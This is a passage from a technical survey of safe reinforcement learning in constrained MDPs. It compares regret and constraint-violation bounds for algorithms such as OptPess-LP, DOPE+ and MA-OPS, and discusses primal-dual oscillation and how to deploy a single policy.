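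To remove this remaining link, the algorithm rounds λ to a grid, and the proof covers every value on the grid at once. This increases the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the number of grid values only through its logarithm. For H = 10 and ε = 1, the grid has on the order of 10,000 values, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.

The proof also has to cover every possible record of which data the learner used for which estimate. To limit the number of such records, the learner updates its estimates only when the number of visits to some combination of state, action and step has doubled. A combination can trigger at most about 20 updates in a million episodes. If the learner updated after every episode, the number of records would grow exponentially with K. Each new estimate uses only the visits since the previous update, which keeps the batches separate. The learner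 therefore ignores between half and three quarters of its data on a combination, but this changes the bound only by a constant factor.

The third change is a bonus based on variance. Instead of assuming that the value of the next state could vary over the whole range from 0 to H, the learner estimates its variance v and uses a bonus of roughly √(v/n) + H/n. Along an episode, these variances add up to about the variance of the episode's total, which is at most of order H², whereas H separate worst cases would add up to H³. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of the main parts of the bonuses by

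√(sum of 1/n) × √(sum of v) ≈ √(SAH) × √(H²K) = √(SAH³K)

Doubling keeps the first sum to the order of SAH, up to a logarithm. The result matches the best rate for ordinary MDPs.

One step of the published proof needs more support. The variance depends on the policy, so changing a later decision also changes the bonuses at earlier steps. Backward induction normally relies on rewards that do not change in this way. Liu, Li and Yang treat the adjusted rewards and costs as fixed when they solve for the policy and when they apply strong duality. They also truncate values outside the possible range, which Efroni and colleagues had found hard to reconcile with linear programming. A different argument might fill the gap.

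### Episode counts and the lower bounds behind them

The theorems cover two versions of the algorithm. For relaxed feasibility, it plans with a budget of b + τ, where τ = ε/2. For strict feasibility, it plans with b − Δ, where Δ = εζ/(2H):

| | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | √(SAH³K) | √(SAH³K) + KHΔ/ζ |
| Signed violation | √(SAH³K) + Kτ | √(SAH³K) − KΔ, or 0 if this is negative |
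| Episodes needed | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |

These bounds leave out constants, logarithms, and the errors from the finite grid and the finite number of rounds. More computation can make both errors as small as necessary. With 10 steps and ε = 1, the relaxed-feasibility theorem uses on the order of 10,000 rounds per episode.

The strict count follows from the violation bound. The safety margin saves Δ per episode, so it offsets the learning errors once KΔ reaches √(SAH³K). Solving for K gives

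K = SAH³/Δ² = 4SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)

With 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ε = ζ = 1, the formulas in the table give 500,000 episodes for relaxed feasibility and 50 million for strict feasibility. The factor of 4 raises the strict feasibility figure to 200 million.

For relaxed feasibility, Liu, Li and Yang compare their result with a lower bound of order SAH³/ε² by Domingues and coworkers. That bound is for ordinary episodic MDPs, so it applies directly to CMDPs, as in the simulator setting.

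It is less certain that the upper and lower bounds match for strict feasibility. Liu, Li and Yang start from the simulator lower bound by Vaswani and colleagues, SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²), and state that it "translates to" SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for episodic problems. They justify the move from a simulator to online learning by noting that a simulator can generate episodes, so no online algorithm can beat a simulator lower bound. They do not prove that the bound carries over from discounted to episodic problems.

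Replacing 1/(1−γ) by H gives SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) individual samples. Since an episode contains H samples, this is SAH⁴/(ε²ζ²) episodes, a factor of H below the upper bound. In ordinary MDPs, the missing factor appears because the transition probabilities in an episodic problem can differ at each step, so the learner has to estimate H sets of them. The same is probably true under strict feasibility, but it would need its own proof.

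Liu, Li and Yang consider only one constraint and assume that the learner knows the reward and cost functions, whereas Efroni and colleagues allow several constraints and unknown rewards and costs. Liu, Li and Yang expect their results to hold even if the learner doesn't know these functions.

The paper is inconsistent about what else the learner must know. Its discussion of related work says it builds on the assumption that a safe policy and its true cost are known, but neither the algorithm nor the theorems use such a policy. The algorithm instead takes ζ as input, which matters only under strict feasibility, because none of the settings in the relaxed theorem depends on it. A known policy with cost c₀ below the budget b would help in the strict case, because b − c₀ is a lower bound on ζ. The learner could use this bound in place of ζ, but would need more episodes if the bound is much smaller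 than ζ.

### How far over budget the learner may go

Even under strict feasibility, the learner can spend far more than the budget before it returns a policy that meets it. The violation theorem holds for any number of episodes, so it also shows how much overspending it permits in shorter runs with the same margin. In the example with 200 million episodes, Δ is 0.05, and the bounds without constants and logarithms are:

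| Episodes | Total violation permitted | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 0.95 |
| 50 million | 2.5 million | 0.05 |
| 200 million | 0 | 0 |

For the first 5,000 episodes, the bound does not restrict the learner, because an episode of 10 steps cannot cost more than 10. The total violation it permits peaks at 2.5 million after 50 million episodes. The learner then has another 150 million episodes to offset this violation by staying below the budget.

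The paper's constants lengthen the early phase. With δ = 0.05, the second part of the bonus is about 27,000/n in the relaxed example with 500,000 episodes. It exceeds 10, the highest possible total cost, until n, the number of visits in the current batch for a combination of state, action and step, reaches about 2,700. Until then, the learner estimates the total cost from taking that action through the end of the episode as zero. After 500,000 episodes, the average combination has had only 1,000 visits, so the learner may still do much of its planning as if there were no budget.

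## Keeping every learning episode within the budget

An optimistic learner exceeds the budget at first because it assumes that unknown costs are low. A learner that must keep every episode within the budget has to assume instead that unknown costs are as high as they could be. This is possible only if it already knows at least one policy that stays within the budget.

### Why the learner needs a safe policy in advance

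Suppose the learner in the two-action example knows that one action has cost 1 and the other has cost 0, but not which is which. If it chooses one action with probability p, its expected cost is p in one case and 1−p in the other. The larger of these is at least 0.5, so every first policy exceeds a budget of 0.3 in at least one of the two cases.

The usual remedy is a safe baseline, a policy whose cost the learner knows is below the budget. This might be the controller already in use. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy et al., 2021) points out that such a policy is usually inexpert and does not visit enough of the environment for the learner to learn everything it needs. In the two-action example, a learner that always chooses "safe" gets no data about "fast", however many episodes it runs.

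Bura and colleagues assume that the learner knows the baseline's expected cost exactly. In practice, an operator would estimate this cost from logged episodes, which gives only an upper bound. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) requires only such a bound. If the baseline costs more than the operator believes, the guarantees do not hold.

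A learner without a baseline can still limit its constraint violations. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give an algorithm for a learner that knows only how far below the budget some unknown policy can stay. The algorithm uses a shrinking safety margin and keeps the total signed violation below a constant, regardless of the number of episodes. Zuo and Stradi also describe an algorithm by Stradi and coworkers that first searches for a safe policy, with a total positive violation of order 1/ζ⁴, where ζ is the Slater constant.

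### Trying the fast action more often as evidence accumulates

In a variant of the two-action example, the learner knows that safe costs 0 and that fast earns 1. It does not know the cost of fast, which varies randomly between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5. The best policy within the budget of 0.3 chooses fast with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

To stay within the budget, the learner computes an upper confidence bound u on the mean cost of fast and chooses fast with probability 0.3/u. As long as the true mean is at most u, the expected cost is at most u × 0.3/u = 0.3. Before the first try, u is 1. After n tries, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

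u = average observed cost + √(ln 20 / (2n))

or 1 if this is larger. If the average is 0.5, the permitted probability rises as follows:

| Tries of fast | Upper bound u | Permitted probability of fast | True expected cost | Reward lost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 600 | 0.55 | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.055 |
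| 15,000 | 0.51 | 0.588 | 0.294 | 0.012 |

The first 150 tries take about 340 episodes, because the learner chooses safe in the others.

The learner's caution reduces its reward. Let w = u − 0.5 be the amount by which it overestimates the cost. The learner loses 0.6 − 0.3/u = 0.6w/u in reward per episode. It tries fast once every u/0.3 episodes on average, so it loses 2w per try. Since w shrinks as 1/√n, the total loss after n tries is about 4.9√n, which is about 100 over the first 1,000 episodes and 3,800 over the first million. The regret therefore grows at the same √K rate as for an optimistic learner.

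A 95% bound at each n is not quite enough, because the learner updates u after every try, and one failed bound could put an episode over budget. To cover 10,000 episodes at once, the learner can allow each bound a failure probability of 0.05/10,000. It then needs about 610 tries instead of 150 to bring u down to 0.6. Making the overall failure probability a thousand times smaller would multiply that number by only 1.6.

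With probability at least 95%, every policy the learner plays therefore has a true expected cost of at most 0.3. As before, a single episode may cost more.

### OptPess-LP: raising the costs and the rewards

With several steps and unknown transitions, the learner needs an upper bound on the cost of a whole policy. The first algorithm to manage this with regret of order √K was OptPess-LP, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues. Before each episode, it takes three steps:

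1. Add a penalty of (1 + HS)β to each estimated cost, where β shrinks as 1/√n after n visits. The part HSβ covers errors in the S transition probabilities, each of which can affect up to H of later cost.
2. Compute the baseline's expected cost from these raised estimates. Unless the result is below the midpoint between the baseline's true cost and the budget, play the baseline.
3. Otherwise, use linear programming to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose raised cost is at most b, and play it.

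The second step is necessary because the penalties may be so large at first that no policy seems affordable, not even the baseline.

Penalties can also rule out the best policy, so the algorithm has to give the learner a reason to keep exploring. Let d be the baseline's margin, which is the budget minus its expected cost, and suppose that the raised estimates overstate the optimal policy's cost by e. The optimal policy may then seem to cost b + e, which is too much. But the baseline seems to cost at most b − d/2, so a mixture that gives it weight q seems affordable if

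(1−q)e ≤ q × d/2

A weight of at most 2e/d is enough, and the mixture loses at most 2eH/d in reward. OptPess-LP raises the estimated rewards enough to make up for this loss. With H = 10 and d = 1, the reward bonus has to be about 20 times the overstatement in cost. As a result, the learner tends to choose policies within the budget that visit poorly known states and actions. H/d appears in the regret bound for the same reason.

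### DOPE: optimism about the transitions as well

When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, they found that it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), adds a second kind of optimism by choosing a policy together with the most favourable transition probabilities the data allow, as OptCMDP does. It still requires the policy's raised cost to fit the budget.

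Choosing favourable transitions might seem to undermine safety, since the real ones may lead to more costly states. The penalty has to be large enough to cover this difference. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, give the argument in a short chain of inequalities:

true expected cost

≤ expected cost under the chosen transitions + largest error from using them

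≤ raised cost under the chosen transitions

≤ b

The second inequality holds because the penalty covers errors in both the costs and the transitions. The third holds because the learner considers only policies that satisfy it.

Yu and colleagues also improve the algorithm. Their version, DOPE+, uses smaller penalties, which they justify with the same kind of variance bound as Liu, Li and Yang. The table omits constants and logarithms and assumes that d is at most 1:

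| Algorithm | Episodes that may have to use the baseline | Regret for large K | Probability that every episode is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | S³AH⁴/d² | H³√(S³AK)/d | 1−δ |
| DOPE | S²AH⁴/d² | H³S√(AK)/d | 1−5δ |
| DOPE+ | S²AH³/d² | H^2.5 S√(AK)/d | 1−14δ |

For all three, "safe" means that the policy's expected cost under the true costs and transitions is at most b. The probability applies to the whole run, not to each episode separately.

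With 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and d = 1, the formulas allow for 50 billion, 500 million and 50 million baseline episodes. The 1/d² factor arises because the learner must estimate the baseline's cost to within its margin. Even with a single step and 95% confidence, that takes 38 episodes for a margin of 0.2 and 3,745 for 0.02.

When the margin is proportional to H, the regret of DOPE+ is of order H^1.5 S√(AK). This exceeds the lower bound for ordinary MDPs by a factor of √S, so the dependence on H is optimal. A smaller margin increases the upper bound, but the lower bound for ordinary MDPs does not show whether this increase is necessary.

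Yu and colleagues also found a small flaw in DOPE. Its proof requires the penalties never to increase, so that a baseline that seems to be within the budget stays within it. But DOPE's penalty depends on the estimated transition probabilities as well as the number of visits, so it can rise when an action leads to a new state. A slightly larger penalty that depends only on the number of visits fixes the proof.

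### How the algorithms did in simulations

Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a media-streaming problem. A wireless station sends packets to a device and tries to keep the device's buffer from running empty, but it may use its fast service in at most five of ten steps on average. The baseline policy used a fifth of this budget. In averages over 20 runs, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the constraint. DOPE's regret began to level off during the experiment, while OptPess-LP's was still growing in proportion to the number of episodes. OptCMDP may exceed the budget while it learns. Its regret levelled off soonest, but it violated the constraint many times. Less cautious baselines reduced DOPE's regret slightly.

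In a three-state problem with 30 steps, Yu and colleagues found that DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE over 200,000 episodes, and neither violated the constraint. This supports the theorem less than it seems to, because the theorem's penalty includes a term of at least 10⁴H²S²/n, where n is the number of visits. In this problem the term is 81 million/n, which is still more than 400 after 200,000 visits, although an episode can cost at most 30. With the theorem's constants, DOPE+ would never have left the baseline. The experiment presumably used smaller constants, in which case the proof of safety does not cover it.

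### The least regret that safety allows

A learner's known baseline may be much closer to the budget than necessary. With a budget of 0.3, the baseline might cost 0.29 while some other policy, unknown to the learner, costs 0.2. Zuo and Stradi therefore distinguish two margins:

- d is the margin of the known baseline, which is the budget minus the learner's upper bound on the baseline's cost. In this example, it is 0.01.
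- ζ is the largest margin that any policy achieves. This is the Slater constant, which Zuo and Stradi write as ρ. If no policy costs less than 0.2, it is 0.1.

With several constraints, a policy's margin is its smallest one across all of them.

Zuo and Stradi prove that any algorithm that keeps every episode within the budget, with probability at least 1−δ, has regret of at least the order of

√K/ζ + 1/(dζ)

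on some problem with these margins. In their notation, with T episodes, this is √T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

The first term is the price of not knowing exactly where the limit lies. Suppose that a rewarding action costs either exactly b or b + 1/√K. The learner cannot reliably tell these apart in K episodes, so it has to allow for the higher cost. If its cheapest alternative costs b − ζ and earns much less, it must choose that alternative with probability q, where

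(1−q)/√K ≤ qζ

so q is about 1/(ζ√K). Over K episodes, the learner chooses the alternative about √K/ζ times. With K = 10,000 and ζ = 0.1, q is 0.091, which means about 900 episodes. If the rewarding action actually costs b, this caution was unnecessary and all the lost reward counts as regret.

The second term charges for starting from a poor baseline. Take the budget of 0.3 and the baseline that costs 0.29, and add two rewarding actions. One costs 0.2 and the other 0.6, but the learner does not know which is which. If it tries both equally often, their average cost is 0.4, so it can give them a total probability of only 0.01/0.11 ≈ 9%. In general, this probability is of order d/ζ. Finding out which action is cheaper takes on the order of 1/ζ² tries, so it takes about

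1/ζ² × ζ/d = 1/(dζ)

episodes, or 1,000 in this example. Most of them use the baseline and earn little. The learner pays this price only once, so the first term is larger when K exceeds 1/d².

The theorem applies to a setting where an adversary can change the losses (negative rewards) between episodes, while the costs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Regret compares the learner with the best feasible policy in hindsight. The hard problems have one state, one step and three actions, with ζ at most 1/8 and K at least 1/(dζ). The argument outlined in the paper relies on uncertainty about the costs and does not seem to need losses that change, so the bound may also hold for fixed rewards, but the theorem does not cover that case.

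### Finding a better baseline

Zuo and Stradi match their lower bound with an algorithm called MA-OPS, up to logarithms and the dependence on the numbers of states, actions and steps. It first looks for a policy with a larger margin than the baseline's. In each round, it selects the policy whose margin could be largest according to the data, and computes that policy's worst plausible cost w. If w exceeds b, MA-OPS plays the baseline instead with probability

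(w − b) / (w − β)

where β is the upper bound on the baseline's cost. With b = 0.3, β = 0.1 and w = 0.8, this is 0.5/0.7 ≈ 71%, which brings the expected cost to at most 0.71 × 0.1 + 0.29 × 0.8 ≈ 0.3. The learner can therefore try a new policy before it knows whether that policy is safe.

The search ends when some policy's guaranteed margin is at least half the largest margin that still seems possible. The search takes on the order of 1/(dζ) episodes. That policy has a margin of at least ζ/2 and serves as the baseline for the rest of the run.

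For a problem with H steps, the part of the MA-OPS regret bound that grows with K is H³S√(AK)/ζ, compared with H^2.5 S√(AK)/d for DOPE+. With 10 steps, MA-OPS therefore has the smaller bound when ζ is more than about 3.2 times d. If the known baseline has nearly the largest possible margin, DOPE+ has the smaller bound, at least for rewards that do not change between episodes.

As with DOPE, safety here means that, with probability at least 1−δ, the expected cost under the true model stays within the budget in every episode. But MA-OPS decides at random before each episode whether to use the baseline, then follows the selected policy to the end, and the expected cost is averaged over this random choice. In the example above, the 29% of episodes that use the new policy could each have an expected cost of 0.8.

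### Limits at every step

Mixing with a safe policy no longer helps when the limit applies to the mean cost of each action taken. If that limit is 0.3, the learner exceeds it by trying fast even once, because fast has a mean cost of 0.5. A learner that knows a safe policy can stay within the limit, but to test other actions safely it needs further information, such as a known relationship between the costs of different actions.

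Zuo et al. cite work by Amani et al. and by Roknilamouki et al. that keeps every step within the limit with high probability, starting from known safe actions or policies. Shi et al. also require zero violation, but assume the learner knows an initial set of safe actions and which states each action can lead to.

SVAE, the algorithm by Zuo and colleagues that permits violations while it learns, needs no known safe policy. It treats an action as potentially safe until the lower confidence bound on the action's cost exceeds the limit, or until the action has led to a state with no potentially safe actions left.

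Fast has a mean cost of 0.5, and at 95% confidence the lower bound reaches the limit of 0.3 after about 38 tries. Each try exceeds the limit by 0.2, so the total excess is about 7.6. If the mean cost were 0.31, the learner would need about 15,000 tries, and the total excess would be about 150. A smaller excess per try takes much longer to detect, so it adds up to a larger total.

Zuo and colleagues bound the total excess over K episodes by the order of H√(SAK) + S²AH². If there is a fixed gap between the limit and the costs above it, the total grows only as a power of log K. These bounds on true mean costs hold with high probability, but they do not guarantee that any particular episode is safe.

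Some dangers are hard to detect because they are rare. Suppose an action has zero cost but leads, once in 1,000 tries on average, to a state where every action exceeds the limit. The learner needs about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Zuo and colleagues prove that some regret from identifying such actions is unavoidable.

Step-wise limits can make rewards easier to learn because they rule out some sources of randomness. If each safe policy has a fixed total reward, the regret on a given problem grows only as a power of log K instead of √K.

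### Budgets that the learner has to estimate

The learner may also not know the budget. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, give the examples of a self-driving car that enters a country with different traffic laws and a clinical trial of a drug whose safe dose is unknown. In their model, the learner receives a noisy observation of the threshold at each step and averages the observations from a recent fraction of the episodes.

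A learner could keep every episode within such a budget by combining a lower bound on the budget with an upper bound on the cost. Suppose it has 150 observations of the budget, averaging 0.3, and 150 observations of the cost of the fast action, averaging 0.5. The bounds are then 0.2 and 0.6, so it can choose the fast action with probability 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.33. If it knew that the budget was 0.3, the probability would be 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

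Zuo and He's algorithm, SPOT, offers less protection. Its pessimistic version uses a cautious estimate of the budget. The paper's constraint sets a minimum, so a cautious estimate means a higher threshold, which corresponds to a lower limit on cost. But SPOT still estimates the constrained quantity optimistically, and it corrects violations by adjusting a multiplier after each episode.

Zuo and He's theorem for pessimistic thresholds only bounds the signed violation by the order of √K, with high probability. Expected costs under the true model can therefore exceed the budget in individual episodes, although Zuo and He describe these thresholds as a way to "strictly enforce safety". The optimistic version of SPOT has a bound of the same order.

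Averaging only recent observations is meant to help with budgets that change over time. But the theorem on the accuracy of these averages compares them with a single fixed mean, so it does not cover a budget that keeps drifting.

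## Obtaining one policy that can be deployed

Many of the algorithms described so far return a mixture of thousands or millions of policies, but an engineer usually wants to deploy one. In a small finite problem, linear programming finds a single policy directly. Primal-dual methods can handle much larger problems because they alternate between slightly improving the policy and slightly adjusting the multiplier λ. However, the last policy they produce can be far from optimal even when the average over all their policies is nearly optimal.

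### Why the last policy can be bad

In the two-action example, the Lagrangian is p − λ(p − 0.3), where p is the probability of choosing fast. A plain primal-dual method changes p to raise this function and λ to lower it. With step size η, the updates are

p ← p + η(1 − λ)

λ ← λ + η(p − 0.3)

Both lines use the old values, p stays between 0 and 1, and λ cannot fall below 0. With η = 0.1, a run that starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 1 goes as follows:

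| Updates so far | Probability of fast | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 1.22 |
| 32 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 47 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 63 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Stopping after 32 updates gives a policy that earns 0.07 instead of 0.3, and stopping after 63 gives one that is 0.27 over budget. The average of p over the whole loop is still 0.30, because each update changes λ by 0.1 × (p − 0.3) and these changes sum to zero when λ returns to its starting value.

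The method circles the solution, p = 0.3 and λ = 1, without getting closer. Squaring and adding the updates to p and λ shows that each iteration multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η², where η is the step size. The path therefore spirals outwards until p reaches 0, after which p keeps swinging between 0 and about 0.65. With η = 0.01, each loop of the spiral takes 628 iterations and is only 3% larger than the last. Müller and colleagues also saw oscillation in simulations, where a larger step size made the policies oscillate faster but did not change how far they swung.

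Stopping when p passes through 0.3, which it does twice per loop, is not a reliable way to get a good policy. In a larger problem, a policy whose cost equals the budget may still earn much less than the optimum. A dual method also jumps past 0.3 without landing on it, as in the earlier simulator run.

### Which variable should move slowly

Giving the policy and the multiplier different step sizes can shrink the swings. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári simulates a problem that amounts to the two-action example with a budget of 0.5. When the k-th update uses a step of 1/k for the policy and 1/√k for the multiplier, the policy converges to the optimum. When he swaps the two step sizes, the multiplier converges, but the policy keeps swinging between its two extremes.

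The loop from the previous example helps explain this. With step size a for the policy and b for the multiplier, the loop becomes an ellipse, and p swings √(a/b) times as far as λ. Since λ cannot fall below 0, it can't swing much further than 1 to either side of λ* = 1. After 10,000 updates, a = 0.0001 and b = 0.01, so p swings by at most about √0.01 = 0.1. After a million updates, that limit falls to about 0.03.

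Szepesvári objects that nearly all CMDP papers with two time scales slow down the multiplier instead, including early work by Borkar and a later paper by Tessler and coworkers. The policy then has time to reach the best response to the current weight, so even if λ converges to λ*, the policy need not converge to the constrained optimum. He suggests that researchers usually slow down the multiplier because this simplifies the analysis and lets them reuse any algorithm for ordinary MDPs.

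He had not seen a complete analysis of his own proposal, and he found the oscillations and slow convergence worrying in such a simple example. The objection depends on the best response jumping as λ changes. With an entropy term, the best response changes smoothly, so a slow multiplier can work.

### Averaging into one policy

Since the average is nearly optimal, the simplest remedy is to deploy the mixture. But Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that the user then has to store every policy, and that the budget holds only on average over the random draw. In the earlier simulator example with 26 million rounds, a problem with 100 states would require storing 2.6 billion action choices, or fewer if some policies recur, since each repeated policy can be stored once with a count.

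In a finite problem with a known or estimated model, averaging the occupancy measures avoids both drawbacks. The program keeps a running total of d(s, a) for each state-action pair, which is 500 numbers for 100 states and 5 actions. It then divides each total by the sum of the totals for its state, as in the linear programme. This gives a single stochastic policy with the same expected reward and cost as the mixture under that model. If the model is only an estimate, the policy and the mixture may differ slightly in the real environment.

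Combining policies correctly requires averaging their frequencies, not their action probabilities. Suppose one policy always joins the motorway but never overtakes, while another never joins but would always overtake if it did. Neither ever overtakes, so a mixture of them doesn't either. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that joins half the time and then overtakes half the time, so it overtakes on a quarter of trips. If overtaking has a cost, this policy can exceed a budget that both original policies met. Averaging the frequencies gives a policy that joins half the time and never overtakes, as the mixture does.

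This method is hard to use with neural networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain that averaging the parameters of several networks does not average their policies, and that finding a compact description of the average policy is also a hard problem. They state that drawing actions from the average policy preserves the long-run guarantees. The motorway example shows that this is true when the average is a mixture of the policies or is based on averaged frequencies, but not in general when action probabilities are averaged state by state.

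### Keeping the multiplier running

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead deploy the multiplier along with the policy. Their policy takes both the state s and the current λ as inputs, and the method has two phases:

1. In training, the program draws random pairs of s and λ and learns a policy that maximises reward minus λ times cost for every λ. Each fixed λ gives an ordinary MDP, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm will do.
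2. In use, λ starts at 0. After every T₀ steps, the system adds η times the difference between the average cost over those steps and the budget, and sets λ to 0 if the result is negative.

As long as the multiplier never hits 0, it is proportional to the total overspending so far, and the policy becomes more cautious as this total grows. In a repeated two-action example with η = 0.1 and T₀ = 1, the system settles into choosing the fast action on three steps out of every ten. The multiplier alone thus produces a schedule like Ross's round-robin policy, without random draws.

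The theorem assumes that some policy stays strictly within every budget, that no single step's cost differs from its budget by more than B, and that the average cost over T₀ steps is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. Under these assumptions, the run's long-run average cost is within budget with probability 1, and its expected long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum. For the two-action example with η = 0.1 and B = 0.7, the loss is at most 0.0245. The unbiasedness assumption may fail in practice, so an appendix gives a more technical version that relies on a suitable choice of T₀ instead.

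For a system that runs indefinitely, this is a stronger guarantee than a mixture gives, because a running multiplier brings each system back to its budget. But the updates must never stop, because the policy for the current λ may be far from optimal. The system also has to measure its costs while in use.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the method on the monitoring problem with a base and two regions, where the agent must spend a third of its time in each region. They ran 1,000 rollouts of ten steps, with η = 0.5. The agent's probability of staying in region 1 jumped from 0 to 1 when that region's multiplier passed 1, so the policy never resembled the optimal policy, which stays there with probability 1/2. Over the whole run, the agent still spent a third of its time in region 1.

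A primal-dual method switched in the same way over 400,000 rollouts, but with a delay. The multiplier passed 1 at around rollout 382,000, but the policy changed only at around rollout 390,000 because it had to be relearned. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger. The length of the delay is partly due to the step sizes, since the multiplier's step was 200 times smaller than in the other run.

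A larger test used a square area with four regions, in which the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. After a million training iterations, the trained policy, with its running multipliers, met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. This supports the claim about feasibility but not the one about reward, because the task had no reward to maximise. The agent's requirements also added up to only half of its time, and it exceeded them comfortably on average.

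*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a similar idea during learning. It augments the state with a variable that approximates the total violation so far, and proves that the total violation is at most of order √T over T steps.

### Damping the oscillation

A plain primal-dual method can also converge to a single policy if each update pulls the policy and the multiplier back slightly. Müller and colleagues do this with the entropy and multiplier terms described earlier, which make the solution unique. For one cost constraint, their updates are

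new π(a | s) proportional to π(a | s) × exp(η Q(s, a))

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(C(π) − b), kept between 0 and Λ

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and then following π, where each step counts r − λc − τ log π(a | s). Setting τ = 0 gives the plain method. In the two-action example, the policy update is easiest to read in terms of the log-odds θ = log(p/(1−p)):

θ ← θ + η(1 − λ − τθ)

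Both θ and λ now shrink by a fraction ητ at every update, in addition to their usual movement.

The proof of convergence tracks a measure of distance from the regularised solution, which consists of a policy π_τ and a multiplier λ_τ:

Φ = (average divergence between π_τ and π) + ½(λ − λ_τ)²

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are equal, and the average weights each state by how often π_τ visits it. For the plain method in the two-action example, the changes in the two parts of Φ cancel exactly when the steps are very small, so the method circles at a constant distance. Regularisation removes at least a fraction ητ of Φ per update. Finite steps add an error of order η² each time, and the two effects balance when Φ is of order η/τ. After k updates, the bound is therefore

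Φ ≤ (1 − ητ)ᵏ × (initial Φ) + (a constant) × η/τ

The constant grows with the square of Λ.

Müller and colleagues prove that on the order of ε⁻¹⁰ updates bring the final policy within ε of the optimum in both reward and cost, with τ proportional to ε² and Λ to 1/ε, as described earlier, and η proportional to ε⁶. The proof assumes that the learner can compute every policy's true reward and cost, which in practice requires a known model. For ε = 0.1, the bound is ten billion updates, ignoring constants. With these settings, the bound on Φ suggests that about 1/(ητ), or ε⁻⁸, updates would be enough, up to a logarithmic factor, so the theorem's bound may be loose.

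When the model is unknown, the learner uses optimistic estimates instead of true values. Müller and colleagues prove that positive regret and positive violation then both grow no faster than K^0.93. With τ = K^(−1/7) and Λ proportional to K^(1/14), the error in each episode includes terms proportional to τΛ and 1/Λ, both of order K^(−1/14). Adding these up over K episodes gives K^(13/14) ≈ K^0.93. Halving the guaranteed average error therefore takes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 times as many episodes.

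The theorem's settings for η and Λ depend on the Slater constant ζ, so a user who wants this guarantee needs to know ζ or a lower bound on it, even though the paper describes the algorithm as needing no prior knowledge of the CMDP.

In simulations, Müller and colleagues compared the regularised and plain methods on randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps. They made the reward and the constraint conflict because the policies would probably have oscillated little otherwise. The plain method kept exceeding the budget throughout the simulation, while the regularised method's oscillations died down. However, the plain method did better on signed regret.

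Müller and colleagues infer from the persistent oscillations that the plain method's positive violation grows linearly, though they acknowledge that the curve of the total may look sublinear over the simulated period. They chose the step size and regularisation by experiment. With the theorem's settings, the benefit would have taken many more episodes to appear.

### Penalising only the excess

Linear programming achieves positive regret and violation of order √K, much lower than K^0.93. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) matches that rate with a primal-dual method when the model is unknown and the learner sees only the rewards and costs of the actions it takes. After each episode, the method sets the multiplier to (H+1)/ζ if the policy's optimistically estimated cost exceeds the budget, and to 0 otherwise.

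Leaving estimation errors aside, each policy π thus receives the score

R(π) − Λ[C(π) − b]₊, with Λ = (H+1)/ζ

In the two-action example, Λ is 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7. The score rises with p, the probability of choosing fast, up to 0.3 and then falls by about 5.7 per unit of p, so the best policy chooses fast with probability exactly 0.3. A fixed weight on cost can't achieve this because it also rewards a policy for staying further below the budget, whereas the penalty here applies only to cost above the budget.

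A short argument shows why errors cannot cancel. The multiplier changes between episodes, so Stradi and colleagues update the policy with an algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary may change. Its total shortfall in combined reward relative to π*, the constrained optimum, is at most M√K for some number M. Since π* is within the budget, its score is at least R* whatever the multiplier, and therefore

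Σₖ (R* − R(πₖ) + Λ[C(πₖ) − b]₊) ≤ M√K

By strong duality, a policy's reward can exceed R* by at most λ* times its excess cost. Each term in the sum is therefore at least (Λ − λ*)[C(πₖ) − b]₊, which is never negative because Λ exceeds λ*. Since the sum is at most M√K, the total positive violation is at most M√K/(Λ − λ*). Each term is also at least [R* − R(πₖ)]₊, so the total positive regret is at most M√K.

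The algorithm needs ζ as an input, and its guarantee covers the total over all episodes, not the last policy. In the two-action example, the penalty is steep just above 0.3 and zero just below it, so an algorithm that takes finite steps may keep crossing back and forth over the limit.

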